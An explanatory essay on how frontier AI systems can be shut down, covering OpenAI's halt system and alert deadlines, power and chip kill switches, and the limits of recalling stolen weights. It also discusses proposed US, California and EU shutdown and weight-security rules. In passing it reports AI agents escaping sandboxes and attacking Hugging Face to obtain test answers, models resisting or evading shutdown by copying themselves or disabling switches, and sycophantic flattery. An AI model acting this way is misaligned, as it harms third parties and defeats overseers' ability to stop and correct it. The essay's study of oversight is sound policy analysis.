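Most American voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. If isolation fails, a company can use such a switch only after somebody has noticed the problem and identified the computing jobs and copies of the model involved. That person also needs the authority to stop them and a way to reach the machines, and the owner has to accept losing whatever work the machines were doing.

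Finding the right jobs to stop can be hard. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that in the July attack on Hugging Face, thousands of OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox and hundreds took part in the attack. An operator who had stopped only the first suspicious agent would have left the others running.

### Halting one job

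OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. An agent needs new model output for every step, so cutting off the output stops the agent without anyone having to find its sandbox.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring software sends Control Room the ID of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output, the machines running the model check whether it still has permission and reject the request if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the machines store permissions briefly between checks. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate.

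None of this depends on the model's cooperation, which is sensible because Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models had interfered with shutdown in tests. An agent that had broken into the company's systems might also attack the switch, so OpenAI made Control Room fail closed. If it breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the machines refuse all the requests it covers until it is working again.

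A central switch can only stop the jobs connected to it. OpenAI writes that Control Room connects every research job that runs a model, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that it covers all research on frontier models and that OpenAI is still extending it to other research. There may be few unconnected jobs, but they are worth connecting because nobody can predict which job will cause the next incident.

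Halting the output also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Programs the agent started may keep running, and files it sent elsewhere stay there. Stopping Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed the malicious package it had published in a public software library.

### An hour to decide

The 35 seconds start only once a person or a program has decided to stop the job. In August 2026 OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

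Under these rules an agent could keep working for about an hour after the monitoring first detected it, and the halt itself would take only about 35 seconds of that. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry 4.4 gigabytes out of a building in 35 seconds and 450 gigabytes, nearly half of a one-terabyte model, in an hour. An egress limit of 1 megabit per second would reduce the hour's total to 450 megabytes. A company that wants its staff to have time to think before halting an agent therefore needs to limit its outbound bandwidth as well as have a fast kill switch.

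The August rule does make it easier to decide whether to stop a run. In June, OpenAI staff looked into an alert about a test run and let it continue. Now they have to stop the run if they are still unsure after half an hour. This will interrupt some harmless research, but developers regularly save the state of a training run, so a pause usually delays the work without losing what has already been done.

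On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline contacted a public chatbot while working on a search task, which showed how the process could fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the timings.

| Step | OpenAI's target | 20 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Within 30 minutes of the monitoring picking up the activity | Within 15 minutes |
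| Decide whether to stop | Within 30 minutes, for the most severe alerts | A person acknowledged the alert after 3 minutes |
| Stop the job | Within 35 seconds of the decision (published in November) | The automatic shutdown failed, and somebody stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later |

The monitoring worked well and a person responded almost at once, but the job kept running. If OpenAI classed this as one of its most severe alerts, the responders missed their deadline by about two hours. The harm seems to have been slight, but the same delay would have been far more serious in an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

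OpenAI announced Control Room seven weeks later. Jobs are now also meant to stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company had an automatic shutdown in September too, so the new one is worth testing regularly. Staff could pick a harmless job without warning, order it to stop and time how long it takes.

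Other leading companies don't appear to have published a comparable halt time. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its software for blocking escapes from test environments. The software would act faster than any halt order, but it doesn't cover every kind of research job.

### Who may give the order

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* describes a slower process for bigger decisions. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. This is reasonable for deciding whether to release a model next month, but it would be much too slow for stopping an agent that is attacking another company on a Saturday night. The August rule authorizes the people on call to pause before explaining their decision.

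A company's leadership still decides whether to stop a whole line of research. In its policy, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest level of risk until suitable safeguards are specified, but Fortune pointed out in July 2026 that this promise is voluntary. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, rather than continuing by default until someone finds a reason to stop.

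Companies with similar evidence can still disagree about whether the danger justifies stopping. OpenAI and Anthropic did, although both could have stopped at any time. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic had just argued, citing its own 186-page risk report, that it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By late September Anthropic had also paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

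### Withdrawing a model from its users

A company can also stop a model for all its users. This is technically fairly simple for a public service, because customers never have the weights. They send requests to the company's machines, and the company can stop answering. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its public services are more centralised than its research systems and already have their own shutdown mechanisms.

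In practice, withdrawing a model takes longer than ordering a halt. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company took about a day to restore the previous version, partly to avoid causing new faults. In an emergency, a company would presumably accept that risk and move faster.

Users may object too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Nobody had claimed that GPT-4o posed an emergency, so this is weak evidence of how people would react in one. But it suggests that a company will face pressure to restore a withdrawn model if it can't explain the danger publicly.

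In December 2024, a change to OpenAI's internal monitoring software accidentally disrupted all of the company's services for 4 hours and 22 minutes, which gives some idea of what a complete stop would be like. Engineers found the cause quickly but struggled to fix it because the fault had cut them off from the tools they needed. If the public service had a switch that failed closed, like Control Room, any fault in the switch could cause a similar outage. That is a good reason to be stricter with research models, which have fewer users and are less well understood.

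OpenAI followed this pattern during its September pause. Kahn quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that all use of the company's most capable models would remain stopped until it had strengthened its systems. Beijing Business Today reports that ChatGPT and the public interface for developers kept running. The pause shows that a leading company can halt its most advanced work for a week and a half, but not that it would be willing to switch off the products its customers pay for.

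A developer can return a withdrawn model to use with better supervision. After one of its internal models took unwanted actions, OpenAI replayed a small set of those situations with new monitoring before relying on the model again. The monitoring caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged all the actions it missed to be low severity. Because the set was small and OpenAI chose it from known failures, the result gives little evidence of how well the monitoring would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

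### Cutting the power

Cutting the power to a data centre building is the nearest real equivalent to pulling the plug. Many server rooms have an emergency button that does this, mainly to protect staff and firefighters. An electricity company would find it harder to shut a data centre down from outside, because batteries and generators take over when the grid fails.

The button switches off everything in the room, including other customers' machines if the AI company rents its space. A sudden loss of power can also corrupt files and damage equipment, so operators prefer an orderly shutdown, which takes longer.

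Cutting power to one building is rarely enough to stop a popular model. OpenAI wrote after the 2024 outage that it runs hundreds of clusters (groups of machines managed together) around the world. Staff would have to cut power at every site that runs a copy of the model. Cutting power is a better way to stop a training run, because most or all of its chips are usually in one place.

Idle chips are expensive but affordable. Suppose a site has 100,000 AI chips that would each rent for $2 an hour. Leaving them idle costs

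100,000 × $2 × 24 = $4.8 million a day,

which a company that spends billions on computing could bear for some time. Disappointed customers and the fear of falling behind a competitor are probably much stronger reasons to hesitate.

A power switch is still worth having because it doesn't depend on software. A software switch might no longer be trustworthy on a cluster where agents have administrator access, as OpenAI's agents did in July, but an intruder with a stolen password can't stop an engineer from opening a circuit breaker. Obama's person by the power cord is therefore a useful backup, provided that the model is running only on machines connected to that cord.

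### Disabling chips remotely

Some policymakers want a switch that works on machines they don't own. In 2025 a US lawmaker proposed that AI chips should verify their location and restrict startup, to stop people from smuggling them into China, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. Nvidia makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, a type of processor called a GPU.

Nvidia's 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects the idea of building kill switches into chips. The company says its chips contain none and that adding one would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Anyone who learned to operate the switch could disable many machines at once, and the owners could not remove it. Nvidia points out that its GPUs are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic management as well as in AI data centres.

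Nvidia's post uses the historical example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the NSA introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws, and the government's access made people reluctant to trust the chip. The comparison is fair with regard to trust. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia's executives the week before the post because the regulators suspected that H20 chips could track users. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to deny having a switch, but customers in other countries might well share the worry.

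Supporters of location checks reply that knowing where a chip is doesn't require the power to turn it off. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described one method in 2024. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no further away than

300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km.

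Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away, so a smuggler can't use a delay to make a chip in China appear to be in Texas. The method assumes that the reply comes from the right chip, so the chip has to keep its signing key secret. The TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from protected processors, which shows that this assumption can fail when someone has physical access to the hardware.

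This reply answers much of Nvidia's objection to a location check. An attacker who defeated the check might hide a chip or make a legitimate owner look like a smuggler, but could not shut down a hospital's scanner. Nvidia does accept optional software that the customer controls, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built such a location check. Critics can fairly say that smugglers won't install it.

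The objection is much stronger against restrictions on starting up. If a chip needs regular permission to run, whoever grants that permission can switch the chip off by refusing. An attacker could do the same by stealing the authority to grant permission or by blocking the messages. Policymakers could reduce the danger by limiting the rule to the most powerful data-centre chips, which would exclude most of the medical and traffic systems on Nvidia's list, but the rule would still build a single point of failure into machines that many businesses rely on.

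Even a perfect chip kill switch would take effect slowly. If Nvidia's statement is accurate, none of the chips it had sold by 2025 can be disabled this way, and their owners can keep using them for years. A location check could help find smuggled chips, but it could not help find a stolen model running on legally bought chips, because it would not reveal what a chip is computing.

### Copies on other people's machines

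The methods that work today all require the owner to control the machines running the model, so they can't stop a stolen copy running elsewhere. The same is true of downloaded copies of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to use. After Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, the company asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't disable the ones people had already saved.

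A developer can't stop a stolen model by hiding an off switch in the weights file, because separate software does the calculations. If the official software checks for the developer's permission before it runs, somebody who has the weights can use other software that skips the check. One attraction of confidential computing is that a developer could keep the weights encrypted except inside chips that enforce the permission. But a thief who breaks the encryption, or obtains the decrypted weights some other way, can permanently run that copy without permission.

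Police and courts can seize some copies if they know where to look. A criminal group may rent its machines from a cloud company that would cooperate, and a large model needs so much expensive hardware that its owner can't easily hide it at home. But a foreign government that has stolen a model is unlikely to hand it back.

People are therefore right to think that an off switch can stop a known job on the owner's own hardware. OpenAI has built the means to stop such a job, and the failure in September looks like a fault that practice can fix. A lawmaker who wants to require a kill switch could reasonably ask for this ability, but no amount of practice will let a company recall a copy that somebody else has.

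### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers what a government could do if a dangerous AI were already running on machines all over the world. It examines three extreme measures that one country might in principle take quickly and without permission from others: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and a specialised AI sent to fight the dangerous one.

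The pulse would come from a nuclear weapon detonated far above the ground, and it would damage electronics indiscriminately over a very large area. In 1962, an American nuclear test high over the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and its radiation disabled several satellites. A deliberate attack on electronics today could leave millions of people without electricity, clean water or working hospitals, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of a war.

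Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but banks, shops, hospitals and emergency services depend on it, and so would the people trying to coordinate the response. A specialised AI would have to act on other people's computers, where its mistakes could cause further damage, and it might itself become hard to control, although it seems gentler than the other two options.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) describes the findings as bleak, since none of the three options is reliable and the collateral damage would be catastrophic. A government would have to accept most of that damage in advance, with no guarantee of a benefit. It would also need to be very sure that the threat was real, because acting on a false alarm would do just as much damage.

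Governments can prepare for less extreme decisions. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior national security advisers after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was responsible. The answer affects which countries a government should blame or ask for help, and it determines whether an ordinary halt order would be enough. For example, once OpenAI recognised the agents that had attacked Hugging Face as its own, it could shut them down on its own machines.

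## What have laws and policy proposals made of these ideas?

When OpenAI shut down the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, no US law required it to be able to do so. Two days after the company disclosed its role, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to shut their systems down, and would let the government order them to use it.

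### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system or a product containing one, offer the system to others through an online service or similar route, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These thresholds leave out universities and nearly all start-ups. CISA, the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, would write the detailed rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

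A covered company would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the department within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

- a system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
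- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to slow down, restrict or shut down the system, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights and records, and warn users. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order, and the request would be considered denied if the Secretary did not reply within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

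The bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The smallest company it covers takes in about $1.4 million a day, so either fine would hurt it badly. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in about $82 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to switch off its main product. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, which would probably worry such a company more.

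The bill would require CISA to consider a range of responses, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. CISA would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This is much closer to engineering practice than the popular idea of a single button, which the bill's title suggests. But the bill sets no time limit for a halt, so OpenAI's 35-second target and the two and a half hours it took in September might both satisfy it. The binding rules would also be due 90 days after the bill became law, three months before CISA had to publish its voluntary standards for shutting a system down.

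### Would it have covered the July breach?

Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as addressing the problems behind the Hugging Face breach. The bill's text fits that breach poorly, probably because most of the drafting came before it. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach.

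An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The breach began in a set of prepared tasks, which would ordinarily be called structured testing, so OpenAI could argue it had nothing to report. The government could reply that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test, and that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which excludes the open internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a judge or CISA would have to decide. The Claude incidents, which also began in security tests, would raise the same problem.

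Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to another gap. It describes the bill as covering systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill's text is less clear. Offering a system to others is part of the definition of a covered company, but such a company must be able to stop "a covered technology", which could mean any sufficiently expensive model it runs.

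Applying the conditions model by model would also produce an odd result. A model released in 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so it couldn't meet the revenue test until 2027, when a newer model might already have replaced it. The broader reading makes more sense, but a company wanting to avoid the duty would have good reason to argue for the narrower one.

It also isn't clear that OpenAI's agents escaped control as the bill defines it. They attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, and OpenAI had roughly asked them to do well on the test. But nobody at the company intended them to do it that way, and the bill's examples of lost control include a system that alters safety restrictions without permission. The department could probably make its case, but this would be easier if the definition covered any system that enters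 a computer without permission.

Outside tests, the same definition may cover too much, because it requires no minimum amount of harm. OpenAI didn't intend GPT-4o to flatter its users in April 2025, and a strict reader might say the company had to report this to the federal government as an unintended goal.

The 15-day deadline would have made little difference in July, since OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it. It might have mattered in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet, apparently during training rather than in a test. If that had counted as a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by around 10 June, a month before the break-in.

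### Who should be able to give the order?

The sponsors' best argument is that a power with written grounds, graduated steps and a right of appeal would improve on what the government did in June. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and the Commerce Department responded by placing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call reports that the controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time and suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, but by then the government had caused a company to withdraw a leading model, using a law meant for something else.

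Supporters also expect the bill to help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, and thinks customers will prefer developers who can stop their agents. This is plausible for banks and hospitals, but if customers valued shutdown controls that much, companies would have a reason to build them without a law.

Some of the supporters' claims go beyond the evidence or the bill's text. Lieu's office cites the 86% figure from the AI Policy Institute's poll as support for "this exact kind" of shutdown capability, although the poll didn't specify a mechanism. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the bill would let the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe, but the text requires the Secretary to determine first that an incident "has occurred".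 The practical difference may be small, because the bill defines lost control so broadly.

Critics worry about who would control the switch. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, sees a catch in letting the Trump administration decide when to use it. The worry applies to any administration, since the Secretary only has to consult the other two officials and would also rule on the first appeal. A court could overturn the order later, but the company might have lost many of its customers by then. One way to limit abuse would be to have orders expire after a week or two unless a court extended them.

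Foreign governments have a related concern, that officials in Washington could switch off models their hospitals and ministries may depend on. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, which a law with that name would make harder. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about continuity for businesses. The bill addresses this only partly, by asking CISA to consider backup systems.

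Others doubt that the switch would work. Semafor notes that models can resist shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that developers have already caught them trying all three. OpenAI's Control Room partly addresses this because it cuts off a model's output without the model's cooperation, but the bill doesn't require companies to build their switches that way. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) adds that the government would still rely on private companies to cooperate. Most regulation relies on companies in this way, and the bill includes audits and on-site inspections for that reason.

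The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the bill as policy inspired by science fiction. It opens with an imaginary AI that attacks air traffic control and locks its operators out of their servers. Nothing on that scale has happened, but OpenAI's agents did gain administrator access to one of the company's clusters, so the server lockout is less far-fetched than the rest.

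### A shorter bill and a single objection

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed a simpler version. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul of Kentucky objected and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as more delay.

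Paul said the next day that it "would be crazy" for senators to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026). His objection is somewhat persuasive against a requirement described as broadly as Kennedy's. Most of it does not apply to Lieu's proposal because of its thresholds, although a very large company that sold a prescription tool built on a covered model might still have to comply.

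Neither bill is close to becoming law. Members of both parties expected no AI bill to advance, according to an Associated Press survey of Congress cited in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Broadband Breakfast reported that H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before new members take their seats in January. Otherwise, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

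### What California and Seoul promised in 2024

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, specified more exactly what a company would have to stop. It would have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant ending the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative "controlled by a developer". Supporters of open-weight models had feared that developers would be responsible for copies other people had downloaded, and the bill's author, Scott Wiener, amended it to rule that out.

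H.R. 9917 has no such limit. A company must be able to "shut down such technology", whoever holds the copies. This makes no difference for a model that runs only on the company's own machines, but a company that both sold access to a model and published its weights could not comply with the text as written. CISA could probably fix this when it updated the definitions, because it would have to consider how companies release their weights. Congress could fix it now by copying a few words from SB 1047.

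SB 1047 would also have applied to companies that rent out computing power. If a customer had enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to be able to shut down the machines the customer was using to train or run a model. This requirement fits how AI companies work, since many don't own their data centres. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to the bill singling out the largest models regardless of how people used them, rather than to the shutdown clause.

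A few months earlier, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies had signed voluntary safety commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them. CNBC and other outlets reported that the commitments included a "kill switch", but the text contains no such device. A kill switch stops a model that is already running, which requires control of the machines, whereas the decision not to develop or deploy a model depends on good tests and honest managers.

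The European Union's AI Act is worded much more like the popular picture. It will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can bring it to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid. A stop button makes sense for these systems because a known person oversees a known system, much as a factory worker oversees a machine with an emergency stop. The requirement is hard to apply to a general-purpose model that runs on thousands of machines for millions of users.

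### Rules on protecting the weights

A shutdown law does not prevent the theft of model weights, and H.R. 9917 does not require anyone to protect them. The bill mentions weights mainly as evidence to be preserved after an order. They also appear in one example of lost control, in which a system gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Other texts do address theft, but some identify the potential thief more clearly than others.

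| Text | Status | What it asks for | Attackers named | Deadline for reporting a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Reasonable technical, physical and administrative protection | Sophisticated ones, including "advanced persistent threats" | 72 hours |
| Code of practice, EU | Voluntary, published in 2025 | A security goal and specific measures to meet it | Outsiders other than states, insiders and any others the company expects | 5 days |
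| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | A published account of the company's security practices | "Internal or external parties" | 15 days, if somebody dies or is injured |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | A published account, much as in California | Much as in California | 72 hours |
| AI Action Plan, US | Federal policy since July 2025 | New standards for high-security government data centres | The most capable states | None |

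The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the engineers' method. The AI Act requires only an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the models it considers riskiest, and companies can sign the code to help show that they comply. Each signatory must state which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The code then lists measures that RAND's experts would recognise. Companies should keep a register of every place where the weights are stored, encrypt them, check the backgrounds of staff with access to them, and harden the software that handles them, for example by limiting its output. The code also recommends sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out.

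A company may still choose a fairly modest goal. The code's minimum list of attackers doesn't include foreign states, so a signatory has to plan for them only if it expects them to attack. A draft from March 2025 set RAND's SL3, or something equivalent, as the minimum, but the final version dropped this. The change made the code more flexible but left it without a common standard, so two companies can meet different goals and both comply.

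SB 53 requires less. It applies fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, have revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. California doesn't set a level of protection, so a company could publish a weak plan and follow it, though customers and journalists would be able to read the plan.

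SB 53 requires a developer to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model and used it quietly would probably cause no injury that anyone could trace to the theft, so the rule would not cover the case that worries security engineers most. The EU's code doesn't have this gap, because its signatories report serious security breaches within five days, including any in which a model copies out its own weights.

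New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version referred to "sophisticated actors", as SB 1047 had. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to SB 53.

Congress may override parts of both state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective. Senate negotiators want to let the federal government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

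Federal plans for the government's own data centres are the most demanding. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, calls for facilities that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's definition of SL5. It assigns the writing of technical requirements to defence, intelligence and standards agencies. These facilities are for military and intelligence work, but most of the models a state would want to steal are on commercial machines.

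The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a 2025 House bill, would begin to close that gap by having the NSA write a security playbook for advanced AI and identify which levels of protection, if any, would need substantial government involvement. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues raises the question of whether vetting staff would need such involvement.

The state laws, the EU's code and H.R. 9917 do not require an air gap or a Faraday cage. Lawmakers have adopted the popular idea of an off switch but left physical isolation to engineers. This is probably for the best, since a developer could not serve the public with a model it was legally required to keep disconnected.

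### What a precise rule would specify

A precise shutdown rule would cover every model above a set size that a company runs, including models in training, testing and internal use, but not copies the company doesn't control. It would set one time limit for deciding whether to shut down after an alert and another for halting the model after that decision. It would also require a shutdown method that works even if the model has broken into the company's other systems.

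The rule could also require companies to run unannounced shutdown drills, perhaps four times a year, and report the results to a regulator. For incidents, the simplest change to H.R. 9917 would be to keep the exclusion for tests but end it when a system reaches a computer outside the company without permission.

A regulator writing a rule to protect model weights would have to specify the kind of attacker a company must withstand, including the attacker's budget and time, and which copies of the weights the rule covers. It could use RAND's existing security levels. The rule could require SL3 for released models and SL4 for a company's most capable unreleased ones, with an independent team trying to break in every year. Any limit on outgoing data would have to assume that a thief can compress the weights.

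Detailed rules have drawbacks too. Attackers improve quickly, so a figure that is strict in 2026 may be lax by 2028, and a company that has met it may do no more. Congress could name the type of attacker and the required result in the law and leave the figures to a regulator that updates them every year, as H.R. 9917 already does for its definitions. Publishing the exact limits would also help thieves plan. Companies could file them confidentially, and H.R. 9917 would exempt such filings from freedom of information requests.
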